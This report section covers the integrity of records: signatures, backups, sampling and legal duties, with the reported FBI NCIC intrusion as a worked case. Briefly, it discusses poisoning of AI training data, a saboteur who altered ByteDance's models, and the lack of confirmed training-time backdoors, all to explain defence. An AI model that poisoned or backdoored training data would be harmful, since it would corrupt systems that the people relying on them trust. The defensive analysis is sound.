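Software developers have had signing tools for longer, but most of their changes still lack a valid signature. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found valid signatures on 33% of changes to popular software projects. Many of those came from GitHub's website, which signs changes automatically. Of the changes people submitted from their own computers, fewer than 10% had valid signatures. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026), a much larger count, found signatures on 17.6% of 5.87 billion changes. People seem much more likely to sign when the software does it for them, so the factory should build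 signing into its accounts system instead of asking clerks to remember it.

Computing time depends on the amount of data. Gan and Ghodsi report that an ordinary processor needed up to 26 seconds to hash a model with 1.6 billion parameters (about 8.6 gigabytes). At that speed, the factory could hash a million one-kilobyte invoices in about three seconds. Checking training data can be more demanding. In one setup, the checks took up 41% of the time needed to prepare a set of images and 76% for a set of text. Moving the work to a graphics processor reduced those shares to 13% and 5%. For the factory, most of the expense would probably be staff time, because someone has to replace lost keys and investigate mismatches.

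### When a signature method fails

Digital signatures are secure only if certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve the problems behind most signatures now in use. Attackers could then forge documents that pass verification, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

New methods can fail too. In July 2026, the designers of HAWK, a candidate for a quantum-resistant US signature standard, withdrew it after one of Anthropic's Claude models found an attack that halved its effective key strength, according to The Hacker News (2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK. In a joint statement in December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but that these posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect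 NIST's post-quantum standards.

Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) reports that the most sensitive US federal systems must adopt quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031. NIST has since said it will publish a faster timetable for retiring the older methods. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

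Once a signature method is broken, old records signed with it are also in doubt. If the pump maker's method were broken in 2031, a forger could sign a false invoice and date it 2026. But the forgery would not be in the tree whose top hash the auditor received in 2026, so the factory could still reject it. Hashes rest on different assumptions from most current signatures, and known quantum attacks weaken them much less. The factory should include signed documents in its nightly tree and keep the old top hashes after it changes to a new signature method.

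### A valid signature on a false statement

Suppose the factory's purchasing manager enters an order for four pumps that never arrive, signs a delivery note for them and approves the invoice. The manager has the authority to do all this. The signatures are valid, the entries fit the chain, and the append-only database keeps the false delivery note permanently. The tools have worked correctly, because they are designed to show who signed a record and whether it has changed.

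An investigator could still use the signatures to link the delivery note to the manager's key, and then ask who else had access to the key. For the same reason, the Coalition for Secure AI's claim that signing makes model producers immune to negligence claims is hard to accept, because a developer's signature on a faulty model is evidence that the developer released it.

Training data has the same problem. A contractor with permission to label invoices can mark forged ones "genuine" and sign the result. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's models, and attribute such attacks to a lack of authenticity checks. Those checks would have stopped the intern only if the intern was not authorized to sign the altered models.

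If a purchasing manager overstates a delivery of pumps, the factory can catch it by having someone from another department count them before it pays. A second signature from that person adds little if they approve the paperwork without going to the storeroom.

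## Restoring trust after suspected tampering

An organisation often learns that an intruder could have changed its records before it knows whether the intruder did. It then has to keep using the records while it checks them.

### The FBI database intrusion

The National Crime Information Center (NCIC) is an FBI database that police across the United States search for arrest warrants, missing people and stolen property. On November 20, CNN (2026) reported that the FBI was investigating an apparent intrusion into the database, citing two people briefed on the investigation. The Associated Press's *FBI investigating apparent hack of its key national criminal justice database* (2026) cites another anonymous source. Starks's *Patel mum on FBI crime info database hack, citing ongoing investigation* (2026) reports that FBI director Kash Patel confirmed the investigation on November 24 but declined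 to say who was responsible or what they had obtained.

On December 4, *The New York Times* reported that US officials believed hackers linked to China had probably broken into NCIC and other government systems with Artex, an AI hacking tool. According to IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026), no agency had publicly confirmed this by that evening, and it was unclear how serious the breaches were. China's embassy denied the accusation. None of these reports says that the intruders altered, added or deleted a record.

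The tool used is only a weak clue to whether the attackers altered records. In Constantin (2026), *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, the head of a US hacking company says such tools gain speed but lose stealth and depth, which would make careful editing of records less likely. But IANS also quotes a Microsoft warning that Artex can give an attacker lasting, privileged access within minutes.

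According to WPXI (2026), a former FBI official told CNN that the concerns included both theft and the possibility that the hackers could "compromise the accuracy of the information that officers rely on". If hackers only copy records, the people named in them can be harmed, but police still have correct information. A false record could lead to a wrongful arrest, and a missing one could let an armed fugitive drive away from a traffic stop.

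### How police confirm a match

An NCIC match alone does not justify an arrest. The officer's agency must first contact the agency that entered the record. That agency checks that the record describes the same person and that the warrant is still in force, and decides whether it wants the person brought back. It has 10 minutes to answer an urgent request and an hour for a routine one. Police must also confirm a match before they seize stolen property or block a gun purchase. A warrant that an intruder invented should fail this check, because the agency named in the record would have no such warrant.

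Checking a record against the original can still reveal an error too late to prevent harm. EPIC (2019), a privacy campaign group, cites *Herring v. United States*, a Supreme Court case about an accidental error. In 2004 an Alabama officer asked a neighbouring county about Bennie Herring, and a clerk there found an active warrant listed on her computer. When she looked for the paper copy, she discovered that a court had withdrawn the warrant five months earlier. She called back within about 15 minutes, but the officer had already arrested and searched Herring.

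Confirmation also begins only after a search finds something. If an intruder deleted a genuine warrant or changed one digit of the number plate in a stolen car's record, the search would return nothing and nobody would call to confirm it. Some files, such as those on gang members and violent people, only warn officers and need no confirmation. For a possible match with the terrorist watchlist, officers are told to contact the FBI's Threat Screening Center. But officers at 12 of the 26 police agencies interviewed by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) did not consistently report such encounters.

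Agencies also check most of their records against the original documents after two to three months, and then about once a year. An altered four-month-old warrant record might therefore go about ten months before its next routine review. A deleted record would not be on the review list, so an agency would have to compare its own warrant files with NCIC to notice it was missing.

### Finding the date of first access

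NIST has published three practice guides on data integrity. *Identifying and Protecting Assets Against Ransomware and Other Destructive Events* covers preparation, *Detecting and Responding to Ransomware and Other Destructive Events* (2020) covers attacks in progress, and *Recovering from Ransomware and Other Destructive Events* (2020) covers repair. The recovery guide is meant to help organisations establish what changed, when, by whom and with what effect, and return the data to its last known good state. It starts from an attack that has already been detected, so an organisation that only suspects tampering has to do more of the work itself.

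The first task is to establish when the intruder got in. Suppose a factory discovers on June 10 that someone has stolen an administrator's password, and its logs show a login from an unfamiliar address on April 20. The intruder was inside by that date but may have arrived earlier. If the logs go back only to April 20, the factory has no evidence about the weeks before. It could then assume the intrusion began on an earlier date that it can justify, such as the day it created the administrator's account, but even that date could be too late if the intruder had another way in.

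The date of discovery is a poor substitute for the date tampering began. Greig (2026), in *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center*, writes that the attack happened on Thursday, November 19, but CNN's report establishes only that FBI officials had learned of it by then. If investigators treated that Thursday as the start, they would wrongly assume that every earlier record was safe.

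NCIC has an advantage over many company systems because it keeps a long history. According to the FBI's *Privacy Act of 1974; Systems of Records* (2026), the NCIC transaction log covers every entry, update, search and cancellation, and the FBI now keeps it for the life of the system. Investigators can use the log to list changes that users made through the normal software. But an intruder who wrote directly to the database might leave no entry, and the log would show one who used a police officer's stolen login as that officer doing ordinary work. It is not publicly known whether the intruders had either kind of access.

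### Why backups may not contain a good copy

A backup program copies whatever is in the database, including a false bank account that nobody has noticed. NIST's recovery guide warns that backups made after an attack preserve the corrupted data, so staff need to know which earlier version to restore.

Suppose the factory keeps nightly backups for 30 days and monthly backups for 12 months. The table shows which backups would be left after an intruder changed the pump maker's bank account.

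| When the intruder changed the account | Newest backup with the correct account | Work lost if the factory restored it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days ago | A nightly one | About 10 days |
| 45 days ago | A monthly one | Between 6 and 11 weeks |
| 14 months ago | None | Not applicable |

Some attackers are patient enough to outlast such a backup schedule. CTV News' *US says Chinese hackers hit hospitals, NASA, Senate and more* describes an FBI affidavit about a hacking campaign that ran from 2018 to 2026. The hackers may not have stayed in any one victim's systems for all eight years, but a company with twelve months of backups should not assume they are enough.

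Making backups more often would reduce the work lost but would not extend how far back the backups go. Write-once disks, which NIST used in its laboratory, stop an intruder from altering old copies, but they also preserve any false record saved to them. The factory's supplier list is small, so the factory could cheaply keep one copy a year for ten years. Keeping every email that long would cost more and could conflict with duties to delete personal data.

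### Comparing and repairing

An old backup is often more useful for comparison than as a replacement. A factory can load it on a separate computer, in case it contains the intruder's malware, and compare it with the current records. Suppose the bank accounts listed for 60 of 2,000 suppliers have changed since the backup. Staff find approved requests for 57 of the changes and telephone the other three suppliers, using numbers from old paper contracts. They should also call some of the 57, starting with those that receive the most money, because an intruder could have forged the approvals.

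Records for suppliers added since the backup have no earlier version to compare, so the factory has to check them against bank statements or contracts, or with the suppliers themselves. NIST's detection guide notes that a known good baseline for comparing data has to be created before the attack. A tamper-evident record made in advance would also let the factory check that the backup itself was unaltered.

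The factory should remove the intruder's access before repairing anything, or the corrections may not last. It should also keep a copy of the altered database for investigators. NIST's recovery guide describes three ways to repair a database.

| Method | When it suits | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the false entries by hand | A few records are wrong | Slow, and misses any change that staff have not found |
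| Roll back to just before a chosen transaction | The log shows exactly when the damage began | The database must already have been recording its changes as transactions |
| Restore a backup | Damage is widespread | Entries made since the backup may disappear |

Correcting by hand makes the most sense for three false bank accounts. In one scenario from a NIST guide, malware removes and replaces numbers and common words throughout a folder of text files. Nobody could reliably correct those changes by hand, so the guide's approach is to restore the files from a backup.

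### Tracing everything that used the false data

The factory has to list everything that used the false account between April 20 and June 10, because correcting the pump maker's account does not bring back money already sent elsewhere.

| Where the false account was used | What the factory does |
|---|---|
| Payments | Asks its bank to recall them and tells the pump maker |
| Management reports | Corrects any that counted the pump maker as paid and tells the readers |
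| The fraud detector's training data | Relabels the payments as fraudulent and retrains from a model that predates them |
| The AI assistant | Deletes saved answers and memories, and updates its index |
| Copies held by other companies | Sends them the correction and asks for confirmation |

Lineage records make the list much easier to compile. Without them, staff have to search for the account number, which finds the payments but misses a report that shows only totals.

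If investigators found an altered NCIC record, the transaction log could help them identify the agencies that had looked it up. However, according to the FBI's notice, the log does not keep the search terms from checks that the national background-check system runs on gun buyers. Investigators would need another source to find out whether an altered record had affected a sale.

### How many records to check

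An organisation without a trusted copy can check a random sample of records against outside evidence. Suppose one record in 1,000 is false. The chance that a randomly chosen record is correct is 0.999, so the chance of finding at least one false record among n is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Records checked | Chance of finding at least one false record |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | 95.0% |
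| 4,603 | 99.0% |

Dividing three by the share of false records gives the approximate number to check, which is 3,000 here and 300 if one record in 100 is false. At five minutes each, checking 3,000 records would take one person about six working weeks. The formula also holds only if the checker recognises every false record. A checker who missed one in five would need to check about 3,740 records for the same 95% chance.

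Finding no false records among 3,000 checked is good evidence that fewer than one in 1,000 is false. A database of a million records could still contain almost 1,000 false ones.

Random sampling can detect widespread damage, but it cannot rule out a few deliberate changes, which may be all an attacker with a specific goal needs. Suppose an intruder alters three records in a database of one million. A random sample of 3,000 has only about a 0.9% chance of including any of them, and the organisation would have to check about 632,000 records for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

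The factory should therefore check the records an attacker would most want to change. It could call the 100 suppliers that receive the most money, then examine every account that changed after the earliest date the attacker could have gained access. Police could begin with warrants for violent crimes and every record deleted during the intrusion. A random sample is still worth checking, because investigators may be wrong about the attacker's aim.

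A sample will also turn up mistakes that no attacker made. In a 2017 article in *Harvard Business Review*, Nagle, Redman and Sammon described 75 executives who each checked about 100 of their department's recent records. On average, 47% of the records contained at least one serious error. A company with data like that would find hundreds of false records in its sample and would need logs or old copies to tell which ones an intruder had changed.

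### Too much trust and too little

The amount of checking should depend on what each mistake would cost. Suppose a call to confirm a bank account costs the factory €15 in staff time, and a payment to the wrong account would lose €18,400. The call is worth making if the chance that someone has altered the account is above

15 / 18,400 ≈ 1 in 1,200

For a single €150 invoice, the chance would have to be above one in ten. But an attacker could collect many small payments through one altered account, so the factory should use the total it expects to pay that supplier before the next check.

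Distrusting good data also does harm. If the factory stopped all payments for a month, honest suppliers might stop delivering, and the factory could lose more than the intruder would have stolen. If police ignored NCIC until the FBI had checked every record, they would miss genuine warrants and warnings about dangerous people. Police would do better to keep using the database and add checks, such as also searching state and local files when someone's release depends on finding no warrant.

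An intruder who changed nothing can still do harm by leaving people unsure whether the data was altered. As with a rumoured breach, the organisation can limit the doubt by explaining what it checked and what it could not check.

### What the surveys measure

Surveys often find that people distrust their own organisation's data, but the companies that pay for these surveys tend to sell a remedy. In a report for 2025 by Precisely, which sells data integrity software, and Drexel University's business school, 67% of the data professionals surveyed did not completely trust the data their organisations used for decisions, up from 55% a year earlier. Readers can infer little about tampering from this figure, because a careful analyst might not completely trust data that contains duplicate customers and old addresses.

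The best-known figure on how often poisoning happens comes from IO, a company that sells security compliance software. In its 2025 survey of about 3,000 security managers in the UK and the United States, 26% reported that their organisation had suffered AI data poisoning in the past year. That is surprisingly high, given that a 2026 review of attacks and incidents found no publicly confirmed case of a released model learning a backdoor in training. Poisoning covers much more than backdoors, and companies keep many incidents private, but some managers may have counted ordinary bad data or a mere suspicion. The survey could also have missed attacks that nobody noticed.

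Nobody can calculate a rate of poisoning from public catalogues such as MITRE's ATLAS, because they describe individual cases but do not count the organisations that looked for poisoning and found none. A reliable figure would need a random sample of organisations, a fixed definition of poisoning and an examination of each organisation's data. No such study appears to exist, so the 26% is a poor basis for a company's budget.

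### Legal duties

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, unauthorised alteration of personal data counts as a breach even if nobody copied the data, so the 72-hour deadline for notifying the regulator can apply. A company that corrects someone's personal data must also tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Tracing where a false record went is therefore partly a legal duty when the record contains personal data.

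Rules on financial records affect how a company can correct them. Germany's commercial code forbids changing an entry in a way that hides its original content, so a German company has to add a visible correction. In the United States, publicly traded companies must keep books that reflect their transactions accurately and in reasonable detail, and their managers must assess the controls over financial reporting every year. An intruder's access to the ledger would be relevant to that assessment even if the final figures proved correct.

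Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to check and reconcile their data when they recover from an incident, including when they rebuild data from outside parties. They must also restore backups on systems separate from the one the data came from.

Police databases can be subject to weaker accuracy requirements. In 2019 the FBI proposed exempting NCIC from several requirements of the US Privacy Act, including rules that promote accurate records. EPIC objected that the exemptions would increase inaccurate records and misuse. The FBI's rules still make agencies responsible for the accuracy of what they enter.

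Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks on their training data (data poisoning). This duty was due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed it to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Software that ranks job applicants is generally high-risk under the Act, but the factory's fraud detector probably is not, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include checking suppliers' invoices.
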